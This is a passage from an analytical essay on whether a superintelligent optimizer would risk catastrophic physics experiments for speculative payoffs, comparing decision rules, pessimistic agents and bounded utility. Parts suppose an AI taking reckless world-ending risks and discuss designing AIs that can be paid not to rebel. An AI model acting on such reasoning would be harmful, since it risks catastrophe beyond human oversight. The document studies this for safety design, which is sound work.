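Stronger fields would make an accelerator smaller, but then it might collapse into a black hole. In units where $\hbar$ and $c$ are 1, a region of radius $R$ with a magnetic field $B$ stores an energy of about $B^2R^3$. It collapses if this exceeds about $RE_P^2$, where $E_P$ is the Planck energy. A particle of charge $e$ gains at most about $eBR$, so

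$$B^2R^3 < RE_P^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad eBR < eE_P$$

The limit does not depend on the radius, so a bigger or denser machine cannot exceed it. The charge of a proton or an electron is small in these units, so the limit is about a twelfth of the Planck energy.

*SETI at Planck Energy* (Lacki 2015), a study of what a collider built by aliens would look like from Earth, is more optimistic. Lacki points out that the limit assumes a roughly spherical machine. A thin tube of magnetic field might do better, if it could be kept stable. Casher and Nussinov's conclusion also requires that large amounts of matter never move at almost the speed of light, but gamma-ray bursts, the most violent explosions astronomers see, throw out matter that fast. A particle inside such a flow could have a thousandth of the Planck energy when measured within the flow and the full Planck energy when measured from Earth.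 Lacki concludes that known physics allows a Planck accelerator but makes it extremely difficult. This seems the better-supported view, although nobody has a working design.

Lacki estimates that the machine's width would be more than ten times the Sun's radius if it used the strongest electric fields that empty space can sustain. With fields weak enough for ordinary atoms to survive, its width would be several thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

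Running it would take even more effort than building it, because almost every collision would be useless. Physicists express the chance of an interaction as a cross-section, the effective area of the target. For quantum-gravity effects at the Planck energy the cross-section is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres, while protons at that energy interact in some ordinary way with a cross-section of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. The energy needed for $n$ useful collisions is therefore at least about

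$$n\,\kappa\,E_P\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{any}}}{\sigma_{\text{useful}}}$$

where $\kappa$, about 0.1, is the share of its energy that a particle loses in a typical collision. One useful proton collision takes 0.1 × (2 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁴⁰) ≈ 10⁴⁹ joules, as much as turning 70 Suns entirely into energy. The table gives Lacki's minimum for several kinds of beam, with the share of the agent's endowment added.

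| Beams | Energy for one useful collision, as mass | Share of the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Protons | 70 Suns | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Electrons and positrons | 50 Suns | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Protons and photons | 0.2 Suns | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| Photons | 0.0007 Suns | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Neutrinos | A tenth of the Moon | 10⁻³⁰ |

The proton figure is too low in practice because a proton's constituents share its energy. The neutrino figure assumes that someone can make a beam of neutrinos at the Planck energy, even though neutrinos have no electric charge that a machine could use to accelerate them.

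These are small amounts for an agent that controls galaxies. If it has a credence of 10⁻²⁰ that a payoff of 10³⁰ endowments exists, it is worth using 70 Suns on one proton collision as long as the collision raises the chance of getting the payoff, if it exists, by more than 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

### Cheaper and safer sources of information

The agent still has good reasons to leave new collisions until last. It can learn a lot from theory, existing data, astronomical observations and precise measurements at ordinary energies, all of which take fewer resources and are less dangerous.

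Theoretical work needs only computers, and it can rule out an idea before anyone builds anything. Coleman and De Luccia needed no experiment to find that a bubble with a negative energy density collapses. An agent considering moving into one could avoid disaster by doing the same calculation. But the agent can't learn from theory alone which of several consistent theories describes the world.

Existing data can help with that, and the events it records have already happened without destroying anything. ATLAS, one of the LHC's main detectors, recorded about two thirds of all its collision data in the run that just ended, and analysis will continue well into the 2030s. An agent with better theories could search the same data for effects that nobody had thought of.

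Astronomy covers far higher energies. Lacki considers detecting neutrinos close to the Planck energy with microphones spread through all of Earth's oceans, or with detectors across the Kuiper Belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune. Detecting even one would mean either new physics or an accelerator built by another civilization. The instruments would be enormous, but they would only detect particles that were arriving anyway.

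The chance to observe other galaxies also runs out. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light from distant galaxies stretches as space expands. After about two trillion years, even gamma rays from other groups of galaxies will have wavelengths too long for any possible detector. A patient agent should therefore survey the sky early and keep the records, even if it doesn't yet know what to look for.

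Precise measurements can reveal particles too heavy for a collider to make. Suppose a heavy particle changes some measurement by a fraction $(E/\Lambda)^2$, as in the earlier illustration. A measurement at 365 GeV that is accurate to one part in a million could then detect physics at about 365 TeV, more than 25 times the LHC's collision energy. Rare decays can also reveal heavy particles, which can make the decays more or less common than theory predicts. Euronews' *‘Zeptoverse’* (2026) reported that CERN scientists had found evidence of an extraordinarily rare decay. If Λ is the Planck energy, however, the same formula gives a change of only about one part in 10³³, so the agent would need an effect that shrinks more slowly as Λ increases.

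New collisions are the most direct test and the most dangerous, at least above the energies that cosmic rays have already tried. The agent can work out when to run them by comparing the chance of success with the chance of disaster. Let idea $i$ have a probability $s_i$ of delivering the payoff and $d_i$ of destroying everything. If the payoff is all that matters and delay costs nothing, trying idea 1 before idea 2 is better when

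$$s_1 + (1-s_1-d_1)s_2 > s_2 + (1-s_2-d_2)s_1$$

which simplifies to $s_1/d_1 > s_2/d_2$. Anything with a chance of success and no danger therefore goes first, even if something else looks more promising. For example, suppose a safe search with telescopes has a 20% chance of success, and a collider has a 30% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Starting with the telescopes gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, while starting with the collider gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%.

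A strong incentive to probe unknown physics could therefore lead the agent to spend a very long time on calculation and astronomy. To an outside observer, this might look like unusually well-funded academic research.

### Why a large payoff can make an agent careful

Once the agent has used up its safe ideas, it can still make the dangerous ones safer. As an illustration, suppose it has 100 ideas left, and each has a 1% chance of success and a probability $d$ of destroying everything. The agent works through the list until something succeeds or destroys it. The chance that it ever succeeds is

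$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+d}\left[1-(0.99-d)^{100}\right]$$

| Danger of each try | Chance of ever succeeding | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 0.6% |

If each experiment has a 10% chance of disaster, the agent will most likely destroy itself within the first ten and never get to most of the experiments on its list. If it can first cut the risk to 0.1% per experiment, it becomes nearly seven times as likely to succeed. The speculative payoff alone gives it a reason to stay alive, even if it doesn't care about its existing galaxies, and a larger payoff doesn't weaken that reason.

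The argument depends on the agent having many ideas. An agent with only one idea would have a 1% chance of success whether the danger was 10% or 0.1%, so a dominating payoff would give it no reason to prepare. The argument also depends on preparation reducing the danger. If the agent can't learn what makes an experiment dangerous without running it, extra centuries of thought might leave the danger at 10%.

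### What waiting costs

While an optimizer prepares, resources go unused. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours. Each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could power a computer doing 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

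Despite this, Bostrom argues against hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they could provide. He estimates that reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss from galaxies moving out of reach at about one part in five billion per year. At that rate, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of about 50 million years.

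An optimizer that doesn't discount the future could spend billions of years preparing for an experiment. If the speculative payoff shrinks by one part in five billion for each year it waits, raising the chance of success from 9% to 61% would justify up to about 9.5 billion years of preparation. An optimizer that valued the future 10% less each year would prepare for no more than 18 years.

Even 9.5 billion years may be too low, because the agent can send out probes to claim galaxies now and experiment later. It would still lose some energy as stars burned while it waited, though it could reduce this loss by collecting the starlight or taking the stars apart. If the payoff were a baby universe, waiting might not reduce the payoff at all.

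An agent that wanted a lower cosmological constant would lose more by waiting, because a change in the vacuum would be most useful while the agent's galaxies could still reach one another. Ord calculates that neighbouring groups of galaxies will lose contact in about 150 billion years. After that, each group would need its own bubble of the new vacuum.

### Rivals who might experiment first

An agent with rivals has another reason to hurry. Suppose that each year, with probability $h$, a rival destroys everything or takes the payoff for itself, and that the agent would be safe once it succeeded. In the example of the 100 ideas, preparing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about $1.9/h$ years. If $h$ is one in a thousand, the limit is about 1,900 years instead of billions.

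Hurrying can easily make things worse, though. If ten agents each try one idea with a 10% chance of disaster, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them destroys everything. Hurrying would also do little to protect an agent if its success wouldn't stop its rivals from experimenting. The agent might do better to share its safety research with them or to stop them.

Rivals can also combine their efforts. China's particle physicists have designed a collider much like the one CERN has proposed, but Physics Today reports that for now they are trying to get their government to join CERN's project. They will return to their own plan if CERN's collider isn't approved by 2029. Rivals have more reason to cooperate when a machine is expensive, so a dangerous experiment would be much harder to control if it were cheap.

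Lacki's work gives some evidence about more distant rivals. A proton collider that took a million years to produce one Planck-scale event would use about as much power as a billion Suns, and much of it would escape as radiation. From the lack of detections, Lacki estimates that long-lived neutrino sources with the power of a galaxy must be at least 100 to 330 million light-years apart on average. This is a weak limit, since the agent can reach billions of light-years, and a neutrino collider could be about ten billion times fainter. But the universe also looks faint in every other kind of radiation that such projects should produce. Lacki takes this as a sign that they are extremely rare, though the agent could not use any of this evidence to detect a bubble already on its way.

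### Whether distance protects settlements

The agent might hope to protect most of its galaxies by experimenting far away from them. A bubble can reach almost as far as light can, and Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years (Sandberg and Manheim use a slightly smaller figure). A bubble that started here today would therefore eventually reach every galaxy the agent could settle from here.

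But the limit shrinks with time. On Ord's assumptions, it will halve in about 12 billion years, measured in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space. If the agent sent out probes now and waited until then to run its first dangerous experiment at home, a bubble would reach only an eighth of the volume it could reach if it started today. A bubble that started after 150 billion years would destroy only its own group of galaxies. Our group contains about one ten-billionth of the galaxies the agent could reach today.

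The agent can't put its laboratory at a safe distance and wait for the results, because news, like the bubble, can't travel faster than light. A settlement too far away for the bubble to reach would never hear about a success, and couldn't use the new physics unless it made the discovery itself.

Isolation also lets the agent test ideas in parallel. If it has 100 isolated groups of galaxies and each starts with a different one of the 100 ideas, every idea gets a trial. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then at least 63%, even with a 10% danger per try, compared with only 9% for a single group working through the whole list. This is very useful to an agent that values a baby universe full of diamond wherever it comes from, but much less useful to one that wants the payoff in all of its galaxies, because only the successful group benefits.

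All this assumes that the accelerating expansion continues. Ord warns that the limits would need a new analysis if it doesn't, and an agent looking for new physics can't take continued acceleration for granted.

### Waiting until little is left to lose

If a disaster would make the agent lose whatever it still has, the best time for dangerous experiments might be near the end. How much it would lose depends on its goal. The diamond agent from the first example counts all the diamond that ever exists, so a disaster can't lower the total it has already reached. It could turn nearly everything into diamond, keep one galaxy in reserve, and then experiment. By reserving one galaxy in 20 billion, it would give up almost no diamond and still have ample energy for a Planck collider. An agent that wants its diamond to last, or that cares about people who are still alive, has no such moment, because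 it would lose the rest of the future whenever a disaster happened.

Waiting also protects the agent's other research. Suppose 99 of the 100 ideas are safe and one is dangerous, and each still has a 1% chance of success. If the agent tried the dangerous one first, it would accept at most about a 0.6% chance of disaster, because a disaster would prevent it from trying the other 99. If it left that idea until last, a large enough payoff would justify almost any danger. So the agent might be cautious for billions of years and then take an enormous risk, which makes its past caution poor evidence that it would never do so.

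Very late in the universe's history, the agent might not need an accelerator to get particles close to the Planck energy. Casher and Nussinov point out that a black hole emits a few of them in the last moments of its evaporation. They see no way to make black holes small enough to evaporate soon, and one with the mass of the Sun takes about 10⁶⁷ years. An agent that had finished everything else could wait that long, although it would get only a few particles from each black hole.

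## Whether model-uncertainty aversion counteracts the pull

An agent may have no good way to decide whether some piece of new physics deserves a credence of 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰. An expected-value maximizer averages the candidate probabilities and treats the result like the known odds of a lottery. Most people are warier of unknown odds than of known ones, and economists have developed decision rules for agents with this attitude. Some of these rules almost eliminate the pull of a speculative payoff, while others barely reduce it.

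### Known and unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard illustration in 1961. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes a version with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on from the second urn, which suggests that they think red and black are equally likely. But they would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second.

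An expected-utility maximizer can't have these preferences. If it gives red a probability of one half in both urns, a $100 bet on either urn has the same expected utility, $\tfrac12 u(100) + \tfrac12 u(0)$.

The first urn involves only risk, which is chance within a known model. The second also involves model uncertainty, which is doubt about which probability model is right. Economists also call this ambiguity. Model-uncertainty aversion is a preference for options whose value depends less on which model is right. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, measure it separately from risk aversion, so an agent can have either one without the other.

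Physics involves both risk and model uncertainty. If an accepted theory gives a bubble a one-in-a-million chance of tunnelling, that chance is a risk, while doubt about whether the theory is true is model uncertainty.

### Three decision rules

Let $u(f)$ be the utility of an action $f$, and let $E_\pi$ be the expected value according to model $\pi$. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, under which an agent judges each action by the worst model in a set $C$:

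$$V(f) = \min_{\pi \in C} E_\pi[u(f)]$$

If the agent is sure only that the second urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and its utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on red is worth $40 to it. One of the axioms is that combining two equally good actions never makes the agent worse off. For example, half a bet on red and half a bet on black pay the same amount whatever the urn contains.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take all the models into account instead of just the worst. The agent gives each model a weight, $\mu$, and puts the expected utility under each model through an increasing function $\varphi$ before averaging:

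$$V(f) = E_\mu\big[\varphi(E_\pi[u(f)])\big]$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this reduces to ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises, the agent dislikes disagreement between models. Suppose the second urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, and $\varphi$ is the square root. The $100 bet then scores $\tfrac12\sqrt{100} = 5$, the same as a guaranteed $25.

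Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced multiplier preferences in 2001 for agents that have a best guess, $q$, but don't fully trust it:

$$V(f) = \min_p \left\{E_p[u(f)] + \theta R(p\,\|\,q)\right\} = -\theta \ln E_q\!\left[e^{-u(f)/\theta}\right]$$

The agent considers every alternative $p$ but adds a penalty for how far $p$ is from the best guess. This distance, $R$, is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A high $\theta$ means the agent trusts its best guess, and an infinite $\theta$ gives ordinary expected utility.

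The rules are closely related. Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are equivalent to averaging with an exponential $\varphi$, and Klibanoff and colleagues show that maxmin is the limit of their rule as the aversion becomes infinite.

### What each rule would pay for a speculative gain

Suppose new physics would give the agent $G$ extra endowments, and the agent's best guess is that this physics exists with probability $p$. The agent can spend resources on research that is sure to find the physics if it exists.

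A maxmin agent will give up at most $p_{\min}G$ for a chance at a gain of $G$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest credence in its set. It gives up nothing if $p_{\min}$ is zero, but if $p_{\min}$ is even slightly positive, a large enough gain will still lead it to probe.

A smooth agent averages over models, and the gain can add at most $p$ times the distance from $\varphi$'s present value to its ceiling. If $\varphi$ has no ceiling, neither does the pull, although a strongly concave $\varphi$ may need an absurdly large gain. (This differs from diminishing returns to resources, because $\varphi$ affects only comparisons between models.)

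For an agent with multiplier preferences, the gamble is worth

$$-\theta\ln\left(1-p+pe^{-G/\theta}\right) < -\theta\ln(1-p) \approx \theta p$$

The limit, $\theta p$, doesn't depend on the gain because the agent can always consider the alternative in which the physics has no chance of being real. That alternative removes the gain completely, and its penalty is only about $10^{-20}\theta$ because lowering the probability from $10^{-20}$ to zero barely changes the distribution.

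The table gives illustrative figures for the most an agent would give up, as a share of its endowment, if $p$ is 10⁻²⁰. For the two smooth rules, each model assigns probability 1 or 0 to the physics being real.

| Rule | Gain of 10³⁰ endowments | Gain of 10⁶⁰ | Gain of a googolplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Maxmin, lowest credence zero | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
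| Maxmin, lowest credence 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Everything | Everything |
| Smooth, square root | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Everything | Everything |
| Smooth, logarithm | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Almost everything |
| Multiplier, $\theta$ of one endowment | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

The logarithm works well against Salamon's payoff of 10²⁰⁰ copies but not against payoffs like a googolplex, which take hardly any more bits to describe. Only the multiplier rule and the maxmin rule whose set includes zero keep the pull from growing without limit.

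The limit in the last row is about 25 Suns. One useful proton collision at the Planck energy takes at least 70 Suns, so the agent would not build that collider. It could still do a great deal of theoretical work within the limit.

The limit depends on $\theta$, which the theory doesn't fix at one endowment. Strzalecki notes that $\theta$ has to change with the units of utility, and suggests measuring it with Ellsberg's urns. If $\theta$ were one endowment, the agent would value a bet on the unknown urn with a prize of one endowment at about 0.38 endowments, instead of 0.5. If the prize were a single galaxy, the agent would show almost no aversion. So designers who tested it only with small prizes could learn very little about what it would do with galaxies. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, similarly find that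 axioms give little guidance on carrying an aversion parameter from one setting to another.

The limit also applies to gains that are quite likely. With the same $\theta$, the agent would give up at most 0.69 endowments for a 50% chance of 10³⁰ endowments, if the 50% reflected its doubts about physics. Someone who worries only about tiny credences might find this far too cautious.

### Known chances within a doubtful theory

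None of these rules reduces the pull of a known risk. Suppose an agent with linear utility has confirmed a theory that gives each attempt a 10⁻²⁰ chance of gaining 10³⁰ endowments. No model uncertainty remains, so the agent values each attempt at ten billion endowments, however averse it is to model uncertainty.

In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are often mixed, and the limit then depends on how the agent divides them. Suppose it gives a theory a 1% credence, and the theory implies a known 10⁻¹⁸ chance of the gain. The overall chance is still 10⁻²⁰. But under multiplier preferences the limit is now $-\theta\ln(0.99)$, about 1% of an endowment, because the agent's doubt concerns only the theory. That is about 10¹⁸ times the limit if all of the 10⁻²⁰ were model uncertainty. Two agents with the same overall credence and the same $\theta$ could therefore behave very differently if they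 attribute different shares of the improbability to model uncertainty.

### Dangerous experiments

Suppose an experiment has a chance $p$ of delivering an enormous payoff and a chance $r$ of destroying the endowment, $V_0$, and both chances reflect doubt about physics. Ignoring the experiment's cost, an agent with multiplier preferences runs it only if

$$r < \frac{p}{e^{V_0/\theta}-1}$$

An agent with multiplier preferences and $\theta$ equal to its endowment would trigger a vacuum bubble in the hope of unlimited computation only if the chance of success were above 63%. Success would then be at least 1.7 times as likely as disaster. If $\theta$ were a tenth of the endowment, success would have to be about 22,000 times as likely. Once the payoff is large, making it larger doesn't change these thresholds. An expected-value maximizer with the same hope would trigger the bubble at any chance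 of success above zero.

Maxmin can be much less cautious than its reputation suggests. Suppose the probability that a bubble works is somewhere between 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.1, and a success would be worth 10³⁰ endowments. Even under the worst model, the expected value is 10¹⁵ endowments, so the agent triggers the bubble, although disaster is almost certain under that model. If the range started at zero, the agent would not trigger the bubble.

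Multiplier preferences limit the influence of gains but not of losses. With $\theta$ at one endowment, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing 100 endowments' worth of utility is as bad as a certain loss of about 54 endowments. Such an agent would give up everything it had to avoid a danger that an expected-value maximizer would almost ignore. The problem is limited for a diamond maximizer, which can't lose more diamond than it might otherwise have had. But an agent that wants to minimize suffering could face unlimited losses, and model-uncertainty aversion would make it easier to exploit with threats.

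### Research that does no harm

Snow (2010) shows in *Ambiguity and the value of information* that aversion to ambiguity can raise the value of information that resolves it. An optimizer averse to model uncertainty might therefore still have reason to research speculative physics.

Suppose an agent can make 1 unit of diamond by a safe method. A new method makes 3 units if one theory is true and none if another is, and the agent thinks the theories equally likely. An expected-value maximizer would choose the new method, which yields 1.5 units on average. If it could first learn which theory is true, it would expect 2 units, so it would give up as much as 0.5 units for that information.

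A smooth agent with a square-root $\varphi$ would use the safe method if it had no information, because it values the new one at only 0.75 units. It would pay up to 0.75 to learn which theory is true, since

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1-0.75} + \tfrac12\sqrt{3-0.75} = 1 = \sqrt{1}$$

The information is worth more to it because its aversion would otherwise make it give up the new method altogether.

A maxmin agent that takes both theories seriously would pay nothing. Its safe method is already worth 1 unit under either theory, and if the research shows that the new method fails, it ends up with 1 unit minus the price. Information helps a maxmin agent only if it improves the worst case. Suppose instead that the agent must choose between two methods, and each makes 3 units under one theory and none under the other. Then either choice could leave it with nothing, and it would pay almost 3 units to find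 out which to use, compared with 1.5 for an expected-value maximizer. (If it could divide its material between the methods, it would also pay only 1.5.)

This suggests that an averse agent would prioritize experiments differently. It might work hard to find out whether a promising technique is dangerous, but put very little effort into a search that offers only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a huge gain. In the table, aversion reduces the resources the agent would give up for information because the agent has no existing plan that the information could rescue.

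### When doing nothing is also uncertain

We have assumed so far that the agent is certain to keep its endowment if it leaves unknown physics alone. If its models also predict different outcomes when it does nothing, aversion to model uncertainty can push it toward action.

Berger and colleagues study this in climate policy, using interviews in which climate scientists estimated the chance that warming would cause a major Atlantic current system to collapse. For 4°C of warming, three put the chance at 40% or more, but three others saw no chance at any level of warming. They disagreed much less about small amounts of warming. Cutting emissions therefore reduces both the danger and the disagreement, so a policymaker averse to model uncertainty cuts them more than an expected-utility maximizer would. With a different pattern of disagreement, the same aversion could justify smaller cuts.

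The optimizer needs to compare how much its models disagree about acting with how much they disagree about waiting. They probably disagree more about an experiment far above cosmic-ray energies than about making diamond by known methods. But suppose one model predicts that a rival will destroy everything unless the agent learns how to stop it, which the agent could do by running an experiment that uses 1% of the endowment. If the experiment is safe and effective under every model in the set, a maxmin agent runs it even if it gives the rival's attack a weight of only 10⁻²⁰, because its worst case improves from losing everything to keeping 99%. A smooth agent would also consider how unlikely the attack was.

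### Agents that have to try everything

An agent can also be drawn to dangerous experiments when no payoff is huge. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and must learn how their world works. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a program could generate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position.

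Requiring an agent to do well in every world that a program could generate makes it reckless. Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions after a finite number of attempts. There is a world of this kind that matches everything the agent has seen, but where one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must keep trying every sequence indefinitely. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000.

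Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually either destroy itself or become incapacitated, which they define as losing the ability to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer close to the maximum reward forever, but they say the result holds for all existing agents of this kind even without that assumption.

This argument doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks the wonderful world is, so the recklessness comes from the guarantee of optimality, not from expected value. An agent that maximizes expected reward may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. If the agent values each step 10% less than the one before, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875,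 which beats the safe action's 0.5. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the moment never comes is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops. This works partly because the reward can't exceed 1. If the reward were unbounded, a 1/103 chance could easily justify another attempt.

### Agents that assume the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid new kinds of disaster that nobody has described to it. The agent ranks its world-models by probability and takes the top ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold, $\beta$. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. Because this agent would hardly explore on its own, it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor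 and asks for help less and less often.

Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a collision at the Planck energy. The chance that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model. Each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. $c_E$ is the twin's probability relative to the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the agent's set, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor.

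The threshold $\beta$ may have to be extremely high. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a thousand and $c_E$ is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires $\beta$ above 1 − 10⁻¹¹. If $\beta$ were 95%, the agent could leave out a model with a 1% probability in which an experiment causes vacuum decay.

The result also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true model and that the twins are simple enough to be included too. In general, no practical computer could run the agent. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it never faces an unbounded payoff. But the safety argument depends on the lowest possible reward and very little on the highest, so it would probably also work for an agent that considered much larger rewards possible. The drawback is that the agent also avoids harmless novelties, and it might never settle another galaxy unless the mentor did so first.

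Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper deals with hypotheses that predict only the first part of an agent's future. The agent can treat the rest as unknown, rather than as a chance that it will die, and evaluate it with imprecise probabilities. A theory of physics that stops working above its cutoff leaves a similar gap. An agent that assumes the worst outcome above the cutoff will avoid those energies, while one that assumes the best will be drawn to them.

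### Plans that the agent later wants to change

Agents that use maxmin can make a plan and then want to abandon it, even when they learn only something they knew they might learn. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can bet on "black or yellow", which has a known two-thirds chance of winning, or on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one third. It picks "black or yellow".

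Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. The agent's bet now wins only if the ball is black, and in the worst case there are no black balls. The other bet wins if the ball is red, which has at least a one-third chance, so the agent wants to switch. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so switching whenever it isn't yellow is equivalent to choosing the bet the agent originally rejected. Before the draw, the agent would therefore pay up to a third of the prize not to be told whether the ball is yellow. Good's theorem can fail in this way for agents with imprecise probabilities, which could lead an optimizer to refuse free data from a telescope.

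One solution is to enlarge the agent's set of models until its preferences before and after the news agree. Economists call such a set rectangular. This solution works only if the agent knows in advance what it will learn and when. Enlarging the set can also throw away good information. In the urn example, the enlarged set includes models in which hardly any balls are black or yellow. The agent then bets on "red or yellow" from the start, although it knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

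Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, has a better solution. They designed it for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some features of the world and leave others open, and the agent prepares for the worst case within the set. When the agent learns something, it remembers how much utility each distribution assigned to the outcomes that didn't happen. In the urn example, it still counts the prize it would have won if the ball had been yellow. Its original bet is therefore still worth two thirds of the prize under every distribution, so the agent doesn't switch.

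Infra-Bayesianism would not by itself remove the pull of new physics. An agent can assign prior probabilities to several hypotheses and then average their worst-case values. An unlikely hypothesis can still dominate the average if it guarantees a large enough gain. The basic theory avoids such gains by using bounded utilities.

### Choosing the set of models

The hardest practical problem for maxmin is deciding what belongs in the set of models. No experiment can distinguish a credence of zero from one of 10⁻⁴⁰, but in the table an agent with the first spends no resources, while an agent with the second may spend everything it has. If the set contains every model that nobody can disprove, it will usually include one in which the new physics is impossible. If it contains only models that give the new physics some chance, a large enough payoff will dominate the decision.

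Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set also mixes what an agent believes with how cautious it is. If one agent has a larger set than another, an observer can't tell whether the first agent knows less or is more averse to uncertainty. The smooth rule separates the two by putting beliefs in $\mu$ and attitude in $\varphi$. But the agent then has to choose a precise weight for the models in which the new physics is real, which was the original problem.

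A large set of models can also leave the agent unable to make sensible choices. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts maxmin with a stricter rule, under which one action is better than another only if it is at least as good according to every model. An agent using the stricter rule could rarely compare an experiment with doing nothing, because each would be better under some models. Maxmin can always compare two actions, but it may rank them equally. If some model in the set predicts disaster for every available action, including doing nothing, every action has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer making diamond to triggering vacuum decay. In this situation Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor, but an optimizer that already controls galaxies may have nobody to ask.

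## Other limits on the pull

Aversion to model uncertainty doesn't weaken an agent's incentive to pursue a payoff whose probability is known. The agent's designers could instead cap its utility, make it ignore tiny probabilities, make it discount the future, or give it a goal that covers only familiar physics.

### A ceiling on utility

Forethought recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

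$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth and $\alpha$ sets how quickly more wealth stops mattering. Utility approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so a payoff with credence $p$ adds at most $p$ to expected utility, however large it is. The aim is to make AIs that people could cheaply pay not to rebel. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 per dollar, an AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe.

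For the optimizer, we can measure wealth in endowments. It should give up a share $x$ of its endowment for a chance $p$ at an enormous payoff only if

$$(1-p)\,e^{-\alpha(1-x)} \leq e^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \leq -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\alpha} \approx \frac{p}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 and Salamon's credence of 10⁻²⁰, the agent gives up at most 10⁻²⁰ of its endowment. Multiplier preferences gave the same limit, because the two formulas match when $\theta = 1/\alpha$. But the limit also applies to known probabilities. If a confirmed theory gives each attempt a 10⁻²⁰ chance of gaining 10³⁰ endowments, this agent still gives up only 10⁻²⁰ of an endowment per attempt, and the limit would be the same if the gain were infinite.

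The ceiling has to be low enough. If $\alpha$ were 10⁻³⁰ per endowment, the limit would be ten billion endowments, which is effectively no limit. As with multiplier preferences, small bets are a poor way to find out where the limit is. When $\alpha$ is one in a million per dollar, an AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it looks almost neutral about risk. Yet it would prefer a 51% chance of about $3.9 million to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought suggests training AIs on gambles below $1,000 and testing them on gambles up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which language models' risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly from small stakes to astronomical ones. These results are encouraging, but a model's answers about hypothetical galaxies are weak evidence of how it would act if the stakes were real.

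The ceiling also has to apply to the AI's ultimate goal. An AI wants dollars for what they can buy, which new physics could change. An AI that seems satisfied with a few hundred dollars might want more if the same money could buy 10²⁰⁰ copies of a genome. Forethought expects training on resources to shape what the AI ultimately wants, but describes this as a conjecture.

### Whether the ceiling would last

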